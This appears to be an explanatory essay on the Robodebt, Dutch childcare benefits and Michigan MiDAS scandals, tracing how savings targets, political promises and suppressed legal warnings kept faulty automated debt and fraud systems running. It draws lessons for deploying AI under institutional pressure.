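# What welfare automation scandals teach about deploying AI under institutional pressure

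## The welfare scandals and the pressures behind them

Welfare automation scandals are cases in which a government agency used a computer system to accuse many benefit recipients of debt or fraud, and the accusations proved wrong. The three best known unfolded between about 2013 and 2020. In Australia, a scheme nicknamed Robodebt demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people without a lawful basis. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families over childcare benefits. In the US, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS issue fraud findings that no staff member had checked. All three governments later paid compensation, and the Dutch cabinet resigned.

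The three systems are examples of automated decision-making, in which a computer makes or largely determines a decision about a person. The term covers plain arithmetic as well as models that learn from data. None of the three was a modern general-purpose AI model, and Robodebt's central calculation was simple, but they still often come up in arguments about AI. In *Robodebt*, an essay on the Australian case, the public-administration scholar Don Moynihan treats such failures as early warnings for governments that hope to shrink public services with AI. The resemblance he sees is mostly in the position of the people in charge, who had promised savings or needed to show results against fraud, and who had much to lose by stopping.

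### Robodebt

Australian unemployment payments depend on what a person earns in each two-week period. Recipients reported those earnings to Centrelink, the payments office of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office how much they had paid each worker, often as one figure for a period as long as a financial year. The department had compared the two sets of records long before Robodebt. Each year it picked out the roughly 20,000 files with the largest mismatches. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the gap remained, asked the employer for details. *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), a Tasmanian Times reprint of the overview chapter from Catherine Holmes's public inquiry, is the source for this account.

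Robodebt removed the compliance officer from most of this process. The department now treated the tax office figure as good enough to act on and left recipients to disprove it online, for earnings up to five years old, even though its website had been telling people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. The department could also add a 10 percent penalty to the debt.

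The department put the idea to ministers in February 2015. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed to its development on 20 February, and a cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, according to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its investigation into six people referred by the Royal Commission. The government announced the measure in the May budget, where it accounted for most of a A$1.7 billion savings package. The scheme first targeted 866,857 mismatches from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and later budget updates extended it as far as 2017–18.

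Pilots in 2015 showed that only about 40 percent of people contacted the department, so most of the rest would end up with a debt by default once the process was automated. Nobody properly evaluated the pilots before the full launch in September 2016, when the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, according to its own figures, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had been through the online system.

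### How income averaging produced false debts

Income averaging means dividing a person's yearly income by 26 and treating the result as what they earned in each fortnight. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes the procedure, the department did the following for each fortnight under review:

1. It took the person's yearly pay from tax office records.
2. It spread that pay evenly over the fortnights of the year.
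3. It worked out how far the average exceeded the income that the person had reported for the fortnight.
4. It invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they did not manage to, it demanded back the part of the benefit that corresponded to the difference.

The amount in step 5 depends on the income test, which sets how fast a benefit shrinks as earnings rise. The Department of Social Services' *Historical unemployment (including JSP), sickness benefit & SA income test* gives the rates. From 1 July 2016 to 30 June 2020, a person on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit of the time, could earn A$104 a fortnight with no effect. Each dollar between A$104 and A$254 cut the payment by 50 cents, and each dollar above A$254 cut it by 60 cents. (Single people who were the principal carer of a child had a gentler rate of 40 cents.)

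Take the financial year 2017–18 and a single adult with no children who earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then spends 13 fortnights on Newstart with no earnings at all. She reports zero income in every one of those fortnights, truthfully. Her true debt is zero. Averaging gives a different answer:

- Yearly pay: 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000
- Averaged fortnightly income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000
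- Cut for the band from A$104 to A$254: 0.50 × A$150 = A$75
- Cut for the income above A$254: 0.60 × A$746 = A$447.60
- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: A$522.60
- Supposed overpayment over 13 fortnights on benefit: A$6,793.80

So a person who owed nothing would have faced a demand for about A$6,800, or nearly A$7,500 with the 10 percent penalty. YourLifeChoices' *Newstart rates and thresholds 20 September* (2017) lists the full payment for a single adult without children as A$538.80 a fortnight. The department would have been claiming back about 97 percent of what it had paid her.

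The false debt exists because averaging moves half of her wages into months when she earned nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the department would have spread the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights she worked and avoided the error, but employers only had to specify the financial year. Averaging would have been correct for someone who earned a steady A$1,000 every fortnight all year and hid it. But people who move on and off unemployment benefits rarely have steady earnings, and the payment is meant for the fortnights when their earnings stop, so Australian law tied entitlement to actual fortnightly income. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University who analyzed the department's data for the Royal Commission, spotted the problem in 2017. He recalls in the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that he thought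 officials could not possibly have done such a thing.

Her chances of stopping the process in step 4 were poor. The letter might have gone to an old address or an online account that she no longer checked, and the department treated silence as acceptance. Logging on could have been just as bad, because the website would have shown her the employer's name and the A$26,000 and asked whether they were correct, which they were. The Royal Commission found that many people confirmed such figures in good faith, without being warned that the department would then average them. The debt notice that followed did not explain the calculation.

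### How Robodebt ended, and what it cost

By the end of 2016, newspapers and social media were full of reports of demonstrably wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, the main welfare sector body, had written to the minister listing the scheme's faults. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to fix problems with how recipients experienced it. It resumed after April, when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against federal agencies, accepted that the system followed the law. The scheme ran for more than two more years. On 19 November 2019, when the government was about to lose a court case, the minister responsible announced that the department would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

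In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel a total of A$1.751 billion in debts. That total seems to include the refunds, since *Accountability and justice*, a paper that argued for a royal commission, puts the illegitimate debts at A$1.73 billion, against about 433,000 people. Moynihan links at least two suicides to the scheme. A 2022 class action settlement gave recipients about A$112 million. Their lawyers later appealed it, and on 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the government will also pay A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the payments. The law firm in charge expects to make the first payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start individually assessed payments in mid-2028,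 more than a decade after the first letters.

Estimates of what Robodebt cost the state depend on what is counted. In the Department of Social Services' transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, the minister reads out Holmes's estimate that the government had spent A$971 million on running, suspending and unwinding the scheme. Holmes put the net cost, after estimated savings, at about A$565 million. The 2026 settlement raises the net cost to more than A$1.1 billion. *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, by the news agency AAP, gives a cost of more than A$2.4 billion, which presumably includes the refunded and cancelled debts. The state never had a right to that money, so the A$1.1 billion figure is the better guide to what the government lost by running Robodebt.

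### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents who use private daycare pay the provider and claim back an amount that depends on their income from the state. The tax authority has handled these claims since 2005. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, years of cutbacks had left the authority unable to check claims rigorously before paying them, and throughout the late 2000s it often demanded money back from parents by mistake. In 2013 the government gave it a larger operating budget on condition that it reduce fraud. Shortly afterwards the authority introduced a tool that calculated how likely each recipient was to be committing fraud, which flagged parents without Dutch nationality as high-risk far more often than others.

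The tax authority told tens of thousands of parents to repay their benefits, sometimes six-figure sums, and suspended their payments. Families fell into poverty and couples separated. Some parents died by suicide. The overwhelming majority of the victims came from immigrant backgrounds, and the authority acknowledged institutional racism. A parliamentary committee called its report on the affair "Unprecedented Injustice". It emerged that the authority had obstructed investigations and that the government had misled parliament. The cabinet resigned in early 2021, but the same parties formed the next government under the same prime minister.

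It is hard to say how much of this the algorithm caused. The wrongful demands began years before it existed, so it cannot have caused the whole scandal. It did help determine whom the authority pursued once the money for catching fraud arrived.

A progress letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, reports that officials running the repair operation had assessed more than 69,000 applications from parents by the end of 2025. They had recognized 43,753 people as victims, according to the state secretary's replies in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average after a full assessment is about €40,400. These payments came to a little over €1.7 billion. The whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion by then, or nearly €158,000 per recognized victim, because it also pays for debt relief, wider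 support for families and case handling. The government has made €11.6 billion available in total and hopes to finish compensating parents by the end of 2027.

The number of victims depends on that process and is uncertain. Officials turned away 14,805 parents at a quick first check and recognized them as victims only at the full assessment. These parents make up about a third of everyone eventually recognized. Judges have ordered the repair organization 17,937 times to reach a decision by a set date, and it missed the date 14,083 times. In a 2026 letter to parliament, the government also acknowledged questions about press reports of possible overcompensation (Officiële bekendmakingen, 2026).

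### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan came out of the 2008 financial crisis in worse shape than most US states. Unemployment peaked at 15.3 percent, and the state cut its spending by US$3 billion between 2009 and 2011. Its Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government US$3.8 billion in 2010. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) begins its account of why the state adopted the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, with these troubles.

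In October 2013 the agency began using MiDAS, which had cost around US$50 million, to decide fraud cases automatically. It also ran the system on old claims, some from as far back as 2007. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reports that the state later admitted it had failed to have a person double-check the results and had made matters worse by automatically imposing large fines and penalties. The agency then took the money from people's pay. Jason Doss, a worker from the Detroit suburbs whom Bridge Magazine interviewed, kept a printout of every paycheck the state had taken money from. "It's like being robbed," he said. A woman in the same article went bankrupt.

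Almost every account of MiDAS gives an error rate of 93 percent, but sources differ on which cases it covers. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) sets it beside the more than 50,000 potential fraud cases that the system produced between October 2013 and August 2015, which suggests that it applies to all of them. Bridge Magazine traces it to an internal review of a little over 20,000 claims. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* says that it applied to findings that no human had reviewed. On that reading, 93 percent is the error rate for the fully automatic cases only, and the rate for the rest was still unknown when the state settled the first lawsuit. Even so, the state had already confirmed more than 20,000 false findings, and InsuranceNewsNet reports that more than 35,000 people were expected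 to have theirs reversed.

The 2017 settlement covered reversals and refunds, but compensation for the harm took far longer. Workers sued in 2015 in Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, and the state fought them as far as the Michigan Supreme Court. In October 2022 the attorney general agreed to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Only people from whom the state first took money on or after 9 March 2015 were eligible. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm from automated systems, the state accepts that about 40,000 people were accused, and the lawyers count about 8,100 as eligible. That is roughly US$2,500 per eligible person before legal fees, a small fraction of the Dutch minimum.

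### What kind of technology each system used

Robodebt matched data and then averaged annual income across fortnights. It also had software bugs, such as counting the same earnings twice when an employer's name appeared in two forms, but fixing them all would have left the averaging in place. The tax office did not hold fortnightly pay for past years, so a better program could not have recovered it from the same records. MiDAS automatically issued fraud findings, which were legal findings against a person and carried a penalty. The Dutch tool used a learned risk score and was the only one of the three that resembles machine learning as people now use the term. The score was a probability, and the harm depended on what the tax authority then did to families with high scores.

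This affects how much the cases can teach about AI. Bias against foreign nationals is a recognized failing of learned models, and the Dutch case is an example. The faults in Robodebt and MiDAS were easier to see. An official with one recipient's payslips and a calculator could have shown that Robodebt's method was wrong, and some did the equivalent. The reasons the agencies kept going therefore lie mainly in the agencies themselves, not in the technology.

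### Institutional pressure and robust safeguards

Institutional pressure here means budget targets, political promises, deadlines or competition that make it risky for people in an organization to delay or stop a project. It differs from bad intentions, since an official may want debts to be accurate and still find that reporting errors threatens a savings figure or a minister's public position.

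Fiscal pressure comes from money that an organization needs or has already counted on. Michigan faced it through its debt to the federal government, the Dutch tax authority through a condition attached to its budget, and Australia through its savings package. Political pressure comes from what leaders have told the public. Morrison said in January 2015 that he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'* reports Holmes's finding that this persona made public servants feel pressed to cut costs. The Dutch government had been getting tougher on benefit fraud since 2010, when it began to depend on the support of the far-right politician Geert Wilders's party. Moynihan calls the resulting attitude a "clawback logic", in which recovering money that the state believes it overpaid crowds out every other aim.

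Competitive pressure is the fear that a rival will win customers, investment or prestige if one's own organization slows down. None of the three agencies felt it. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency, for example, had no competitor. For companies that sell AI, it may be the strongest of the three pressures, and lessons from the welfare cases do not automatically apply to it.

The presence of pressure in these three cases is also weak evidence that it caused the failures. The cases are famous because they went badly, and plenty of agencies with tight budgets have presumably dropped a faulty system without anyone writing about it. It is still possible to trace how pressure affected particular decisions and whether anything counteracted it.

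A robust safeguard is one that changed what an organization did while it was still under pressure to carry on. Refunds, settlements and the Royal Commission did some good, but they do not qualify because they came after the Australian government had given up averaging. The pause of January 2017 partly qualifies. Public anger made the department switch off its online system while ministers were still defending the scheme, and the department repaired parts of the website. It then switched the system back on with the averaging intact, so press coverage was a robust safeguard against the website's faults but not, in 2017, against the false debts.

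## Savings targets, political promises and deadlines

The Australian government counted on money from Robodebt before anyone had tried the scheme on a single recipient. Compliance staff at the Department of Human Services came up with the idea. In December 2014 they drafted a New Policy Proposal, the document a department uses to ask cabinet to approve a budget measure. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reproduces parts of the draft, which gives the number of cases to pursue as 866,857 "interventions" but has a row of x's in place of the savings. By 9 January 2015 the staff had replaced the x's with A$1.2 billion.

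### Six weeks to a cabinet decision

Scott Morrison took over as social services minister on 23 December 2014. A week later Kathryn Campbell, who ran Human Services, interrupted her leave to brief him, and he asked for options to protect the "integrity" of welfare spending, especially against fraud. On 8 January an official told colleagues that the brief was due the following week. The compliance staff already had an unfinished idea, so they included it. Malisa Golightly, the deputy secretary supervising the work, sent out a version at 1:14 a.m. on 15 January with "xx" in place of some of the figures.

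In the brief, officials acknowledged that the proposal would need a change of policy, and possibly of the law, because the existing rules assessed income by the fortnight. They also wrote that its savings would "more than off-set the cost of all other proposals" in the brief, so the other ideas now depended on this one. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, objected in writing on 20 January. Its officials agreed that the savings were attractive but said that current law did not support the method.

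Human Services sent the proposal to Morrison on 12 February, and he signed it on 20 February. According to the Law Society Journal, the minute he signed mentioned that the government might have to change the law. His signature only allowed Human Services and Social Services to develop the idea further. The Expenditure Review Committee, the group of ministers that settles the budget, approved the resulting proposal 33 days later, on 25 March. By then, a Human Services manager had misled Social Services about averaging and deleted the reference to it from the proposal.

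The ministers on the committee had little chance of noticing a legal problem. The measure was one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio alone. In the six to eight weeks before a budget, the committee met for four to six hours at a time while parliament was sitting. Its members worked from "green briefs", in which the Department of Finance summarized each proposal, its cost and other departments' views, and they seldom opened the attached proposals. They took the department heads' signatures as a guarantee that experts had resolved any legal problem. But compliance staff had ticked boxes in the December draft's checklist to indicate that someone had assessed the legal risk and that the measure needed no legislation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found no evidence that the staff had asked any Human Services lawyer.

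Ian Hamilton, an adviser at the Australian think tank CEDA, considers the speed of the process a key part of the failure. Hamilton is probably right that more time would have helped, but every budget measure is rushed in the same way, and most turn out to be lawful. The timetable explains why ministers missed the problem better than it explains why officials did not fix it.

Officials began the first pilot in April, after the committee had agreed to the savings. The forecast was now a booked saving, meaning money counted in a budget before anyone has shown that the system can deliver it. If the pilot went badly, someone would have to find the money elsewhere or publish a worse deficit.

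### How a savings forecast is built

A forecast of this kind multiplies four numbers:

Savings = cases flagged × share that become debts × average debt × share recovered

Suppose an agency flags 100,000 people. It expects 80 percent of them to owe an average of A$2,000 and plans to collect 90 percent of that, so it books A$144 million in savings. In reality, 50 percent owe something, the average debt is A$1,400 and the agency collects 60 percent. The three estimates were too high by 60, about 43 and 50 percent respectively, but because these errors multiply, the savings come to only A$42 million, 29 percent of the forecast.

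Errors in estimates partly cancel out when some estimates are too high and others too low, but Robodebt's errors seem to have been mostly in one direction.

The 866,857 cases were mismatches between two sets of records, which did not in themselves establish debts. Andrew Whitecross, a Social Services official, testified that he had told Human Services this in a teleconference on 22 January 2015. He said small mismatches were unlikely to mean that anyone had misreported their income and were not worth the cost of investigating, so the department could not realistically include them in its savings.

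In December 2014 the compliance staff compared methods on the same 866,857 records and found that averaging also inflated debts by 13.06 percent. The recipients had earned the same amount under either method, so someone might have asked where the extra debt came from, but in a savings estimate it just looks like more money.

According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the roughly 60 percent of people who had not replied in the pilots were also counted as debtors, although the Royal Commission judged that such debts were probably inaccurate. The people running the scheme included those cases in the return they expected.

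The government applied the same reasoning when it extended the scheme to later years. The Royal Commission thought officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches in a year must mean a comparable amount of debt. But compliance officers had already checked the worst files from earlier years by hand and had probably found most of the real overpayments, so the remaining files were less likely to contain them.

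Finally, the department had to collect the money. At one point officials told a Senate committee that they had raised A$1.5 billion in debts, of which people had paid A$500 million. The program had cost A$400 million to run, which left A$100 million, as Pedestrian.TV pointed out. Some of the unpaid debts could still be overturned on appeal.

### What the government forecast and what it got

AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* puts planned savings at A$4.7 billion, actual savings at A$406 million and costs at A$971 million, which are the figures people quote most often. The last two match the Royal Commission's estimates in the Department of Social Services transcript.

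Nobody put the A$4.7 billion figure to cabinet in March 2015. The whole package in the May budget was worth A$1.7 billion, and it was unclear whether that was before or after costs. The budget had seemed to present it as the amount left after costs, but in a Senate hearing quoted by the Australian blog Eigenmagic, Campbell said she thought the net figure was A$1.5 billion after A$200 million in expenses. In December 2016 the government booked another A$2.1 billion from data matching and closer contact with recipients, according to ACOSS's *Summary of new major MYEFO 2016-17 measures affecting low income households* (2016). The Canberra Times' *The federal government's credibility gap on the robo-debt fiasco just got worse* puts the total for the scheme at A$3.7 billion in that update and A$4 billion later. The A$4.7 billion is therefore most likely a sum of forecasts from several budget rounds,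 each of which increased the savings the government would lose by ending the scheme.

Robodebt delivered less than 9 percent of that total and about a third of the A$1.2 billion in the January 2015 draft. It needed several extra years of files to reach that amount.

The Parliament of Australia's *Centrelink's compliance program* gives the department's own results up to 30 June 2019, which look much better at first. They seem to cover its compliance measures in general, including work other than averaging. Amounts are in millions of Australian dollars.

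| Financial year | Fiscal savings | Cash | Department's costs | Completed reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–16 | 401.2 | 55.8 | 71.8 | 101,563 |
| 2016–17 | 324.5 | 148.8 | 110.4 | 214,842 |
| 2017–18 | 405.0 | 175.4 | 192.8 | 220,401 |
| 2018–19 | 804.6 | 333.5 | 231.0 | 418,835 |
| Total | 1,935.3 | 713.5 | 606.0 | 955,641 |

The first two columns differ because, roughly, a debt counts toward fiscal savings when the department raises it and toward cash when somebody pays it. A minister could therefore cite nearly A$2 billion in savings when the government was ahead by A$107.5 million in cash, which is about A$112 per review. In 2015–16 and 2017–18 the government spent more than it collected.

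Even these figures may overstate the program's savings. The Australian National Audit Office's *Management of Selected Fraud Prevention and Compliance Budget Measures* found that the department's method did not give its minister reliable advice on fiscal savings, and that the department had no system for reporting cash savings from most compliance measures. The government also later had to hand back much of what it had collected. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$746 million, which is more than all the cash in the table, although some of the refunds must relate to money that came in after June 2019.

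The department's submission also forecast fiscal savings of A$747.9 million, A$775.7 million and A$592.0 million for the next three years. The total, A$2.1 billion, was more than the department claimed for the previous four years combined. The government gave up averaging less than five months after the date of these figures. Until then, its budget depended on the scheme saving money faster than it ever had.

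### Why stopping looked more expensive than continuing

A hypothetical example illustrates how a booked saving affects a decision. An agency has booked a saving of 100 from a new system but now expects to collect only 30. The method is probably unlawful, and the agency has a 90 percent chance of having to pay 80 in refunds, but not for some years. If it stops today, it collects nothing and owes nothing.

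| | Stop now | Continue |
|---|---|---|
| Saving already booked | 100 | 100 |
| Saving that will arrive | 0 | 30 |
| **Gap that the current budget shows** | **−100** | **−70** |
| Expected refunds (90% of 80) | 0 | −72 |
| **Result on the full account** | **0** | **−42** |

In the current budget, continuing looks better than stopping by 30, but on the full account it is worse by 42. The full account leaves out the booked 100 because 70 of it never existed and the agency can get the other 30 only by continuing. Stopping reveals the whole forecasting error at once, so it looks like the cause of a loss that had already happened.

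The result does not depend much on the exact numbers. Continuing breaks even only if the chance of having to pay refunds falls to 37.5 percent. Even if the refunds are five years away, the agency would have to discount the future by about 19 percent a year to break even, far more than it costs a government like Australia's to borrow. A minister who expects to be in another job by then may care much less about those refunds than the treasury should.

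This result depends on the assumption that stopping avoids the entire refund bill. An agency that has run a bad system for two years already owes some of it, so stopping is better if the expected extra refunds from carrying on exceed the 30 it can still collect. The case for stopping Robodebt was therefore strongest in its first months, when the department had the least experience of complaints.

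The ledger also depends on someone having written down the 90 percent. There is no sign that anyone at Human Services put such a figure in a budget document, and not asking for legal advice was the easiest way to keep it out. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, competent independent legal advice before March 2015 would very likely have stopped the scheme unless the government first changed the law. Whiteford, the professor who had analyzed the department's data, argues in an academic article that the outcomes were foreseeable at the start. Both judgments benefit from hindsight, but Social Services officials had predicted in November 2014 that a tribunal or court would not accept the debts, so the risk of refunds was not hard to imagine at the time.

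Public promises had a similar effect. Throughout 2016, senior managers pressed staff for results and reported record numbers of reviews and large savings to the minister. Their briefings left out staff concerns and system faults, and the minister used them to promote the scheme as a success. By the time newspapers were widely reporting wrong debts, he would have had to explain why he had praised it. The Royal Commission found that the scheme's decision-makers measured success by completed reviews and savings, which gave them no reason to track anything else.

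### Who applied the pressure

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission listed what had led Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager who misled Social Services, into conduct that it classed as corrupt:

- Staff in the compliance branch were profoundly ignorant of social security law.
- They failed to involve the department's own lawyers properly.
- The timetable for the program and the budget measure was rushed and unrealistic.
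- Golightly put unreasonable pressure on her staff to deliver within those limits and within the early cost predictions, despite concerns that called for independent legal advice and more time.

The last two items are fairly pure examples of institutional pressure, but the list explains one manager's conduct, not the whole scheme. The commission's separate list for Serena Wilson, the Social Services official who misled the Ombudsman in 2017, includes neither deadlines nor savings. Wilson had failed to check that the program followed the law, had shown little interest in how it was running, and had then defended it instead of admitting what had happened. Budget pressure may have been in the background, but the commission explained her conduct without it.

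The two inquiries disagree about Morrison. According to Crikey's *Robodebt can will happen again* (2023), Holmes concluded that officials had not given him clear legal advice because he had made it plain that he wanted the savings and did not want to have to legislate for them. She also held that he should have asked why Social Services had apparently reversed its view between February and March on whether new legislation was needed. She found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled.

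The National Anti-Corruption Commission rejected both points. Morrison swore that he had never said he wanted to avoid legislation, and the commission reports that every departmental witness agreed he had not said so to them. On the question Morrison had not asked, it argued that departments often changed their minds as a proposal developed, that a minister who was not a lawyer could rely on a document both department heads had signed, and that he had 51 such documents to deal with. It added that asking would probably not have helped. Some officials at Social Services by then believed that the scheme fitted existing law, so Morrison would presumably have been reassured.

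The inquiries disagree partly because they had to answer different questions. Holmes was judging whether a minister had met his responsibility to cabinet, while the National Anti-Corruption Commission was judging whether a person had acted corruptly, which is much harder to establish. But they also disagree about whether Morrison made his wish known, and the evidence on both sides is thin. Holmes drew inferences from emails and briefs because there was so little direct evidence, according to the summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's statement about the departmental witnesses cites the transcripts of Campbell and Wilson, who were both under investigation themselves and were recalling conversations from a decade earlier.

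One of the commission's supporting arguments is weak. It reasoned that if Morrison had suspected a problem, he would have spoken up, because he would have expected the deception to come out soon and damage the government. But the government defended the scheme for more than four years, and the political damage came even later than the refunds.

Nobody disputes that Morrison wanted tougher compliance and had said so publicly. Holmes found that Robodebt was "precisely responsive to the policy agenda" that the departments had heard from him in private and in public. If she is right about the legislation, the officials were following a preference from above. If the National Anti-Corruption Commission is right, they guessed what would please the minister and altered the proposal to match. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone designing safeguards, because there would have been no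 improper instruction for an official to refuse or a watchdog to find.

### The Dutch demand that fraud control pay for itself

In April 2013 the Dutch current affairs program *Brandpunt* showed how Bulgarian gangs were bringing people to the Netherlands for a few days, registering them at Dutch addresses and claiming rent and healthcare benefits in their names. The tax authority paid claims before checking them, so the money was often gone by the time anyone looked. Frans Weekers, the state secretary responsible for the authority, survived a vote of no confidence in May. He promised a tougher approach, and the government set up a committee of ministers on fraud under the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

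The larger budget that the tax authority received that year came with a business case, which required the extra enforcement to bring in at least what it cost. That requirement might be prudent for a program that checks its own accuracy, but here it meant that the people deciding whether a family had committed fraud needed to find a certain amount of it. Suppose a team costs €1 million a year and finds €600,000 in real fraud. If its staff report this honestly, they show that the team costs more than it recovers. They can meet the requirement, without any manager telling them to, by also treating €500,000 worth of paperwork mistakes as fraud.

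Robodebt's forecast mostly put pressure on ministers and senior officials, who never saw individual files. The Dutch rule put pressure much closer to decisions about particular families. The daycare parents had nothing to do with the Bulgarian gangs, but they received benefits from the same authority and were far easier to find. Officials were making wrongful demands before the rule, so it is unclear how many the rule produced, but it gave them a reason to make more.

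## How warnings were softened or withheld

Pressure to deliver savings made warnings about Robodebt unwelcome, but people still gave them. Government lawyers, compliance staff, consultants and an outside law firm raised objections between 2014 and 2018, but the department kept averaging incomes until November 2019. In the Netherlands, a tax authority official advised the agency in March 2017 to compensate parents, but parliament did not see her memo until October 2020.

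### The legal advice of 2014

Human Services outlined the scheme in an internal minute in June 2014 and named no legal obstacle. It told Social Services about the idea in October but meant to develop it alone, according to the Law Society Journal, so Social Services asked its own lawyers for an opinion. They replied in November that averaging might not be consistent with the law, because the formulas for benefit rates use a person's actual earnings in each fortnight. Catherine Holmes's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), also describes a blunter policy advice from the same time, which said that averaging did not accord with the legislation and that the resulting debts might be wrong.

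The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed the legal advice to Human Services at the time. Even so, Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with "policy, legal or external stakeholders". Macdonald (2023) writes in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Jason Ryman, a director in the same department, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to hold the proposal back.

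By late January 2015, Social Services had given Human Services its objection in writing, and the minute that Morrison signed in February still mentioned it.

### How averaging disappeared from the cabinet paper

The objection was gone by 3 March. An honest proposal would have had to include new legislation or drop averaging. Dropping averaging would have eliminated most of the savings. New legislation would have changed the rules for benefits people had received years earlier, and Holmes was certain that parliament and the public would have resisted.

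Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager, told two Social Services officials, Kimber and McBride, that the scheme would not involve averaging. He later admitted to the National Anti-Corruption Commission that he had written the changes that gave this impression and had known all along that averaging remained. In the final paper, officials promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated" and said the measure needed no legislation.

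The lawyers had advised against averaging, but nobody had to answer their argument because, on paper, the proposal no longer included it. The figures should have revealed that averaging remained, because officials still planned 866,857 reviews and still expected gross savings of A$1.1 billion, compared with A$1.2 billion in the minute. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the proposal had really changed.

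The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell had deliberately misled Social Services, but it was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the ministers. It thought Ryman and another colleague might have persuaded him by 26 February that the method was lawful under existing law. If so, he presumably hid it from Social Services because he expected the department to keep objecting, with the budget only weeks away.

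According to Serena Wilson, the deputy secretary at Social Services, Kimber asked her in late 2015 and again in 2016 whether the department should warn its minister that the scheme might need legislation. The scheme went ahead without legislation.

### What frontline staff reported

On 10 January 2017 Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, learned that a long-serving Centrelink worker had gone to a journalist. The worker described colleagues' earlier warnings that the data matching would produce wrong debts. Extracts from the Royal Commission's report, reposted by Self Employed Australia, list five faults from the worker's account:

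- The system counted some income twice.
- It counted income that the rules exempted.
- It got the amounts of past benefit payments wrong.
- It added the penalty where the penalty did not apply.
- Instructions to compliance officers made it hard for them to correct errors.

Officers were not even allowed to check the results against evidence that a person had already supplied.

Less than 15 minutes after hearing of this, Tudge dictated comments for the journalist, none of which addressed wrong debts. The government's media statement called the worker's claims incorrect. Yet the department had accepted that it needed a manual check, which the Royal Commission took as a tacit admission that some of the claims were right. The commission also found that Tudge knew the scheme was sending out inaccurate debt notices, including ones based on averaging.

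The worker listed only faults in the software or the procedure, not averaging itself, so the department could repair a few of them and present the scheme as improved. The Australian Council of Social Service had named averaging in its letter to Tudge a few weeks earlier, but it was an outside critic, and ministers were attacking such critics in the press. Macdonald adds that anonymous public servants told the Royal Commission they had felt silenced, and that some had left the public service.

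### A second legal opinion

By this time journalists were questioning whether Robodebt was lawful, and the Ombudsman had opened an investigation. Social Services already had its 2014 opinion and now obtained another from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that Human Services could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given the chance to provide details and had not. The lawyer cited no statute or court case. The Royal Commission found that the advice was wrong and that someone had pressured the lawyer. Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* dates the advice to September 2017, which cannot be right, because the Ombudsman had it before he reported in April.

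In 2014 the lawyers considered whether averaging was lawful at all, whereas the 2017 opinion covered only people who had not responded. The 2017 opinion did not describe Robodebt, because the department also averaged the income of people who had logged on and confirmed their yearly pay. It had also dropped the older step of asking employers for details, so averaging was hardly a last resort.

### What the Ombudsman was told

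The inquiries' accounts of early 2017 give this sequence:

1. On 16 January Wilson and another senior Social Services official, Catherine Halbert, met the Ombudsman's staff. They did not mention the 2014 advice.
2. On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked for any legal advice the department had on averaging.
3. On 23 February Social Services replied and left out the 2014 advice.
4. On 24 February the office asked again.
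5. On 1 March the department sent the 2014 and 2017 opinions, combined in one document, with an explanation of why they disagreed.

The explanation was that Human Services had changed the process in 2015 to meet Social Services' concerns, so that it no longer needed legislation and the lawyers in 2014 had reviewed a different scheme. The supposed change was to let recipients correct the tax office figures. Holmes pointed out that the proposal had included this from the start and that it would not have made averaging lawful anyway. The Royal Commission also found that officials had deliberately withheld the 2014 instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the lawyers had considered the same scheme.

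The Ombudsman did receive the warning. He had two contradictory opinions from one department, a poor explanation for the contradiction and a letter from the head of Social Services vouching for the scheme, but he decided not to question its legality. His April report, to which Human Services staff had contributed a good deal, endorsed the scheme's business rules as an accurate reflection of the law. Ministers then cited it against those who said otherwise, including a Senate committee. He raised the legal issue again in 2018, but Human Services talked him out of mentioning it in his next report.

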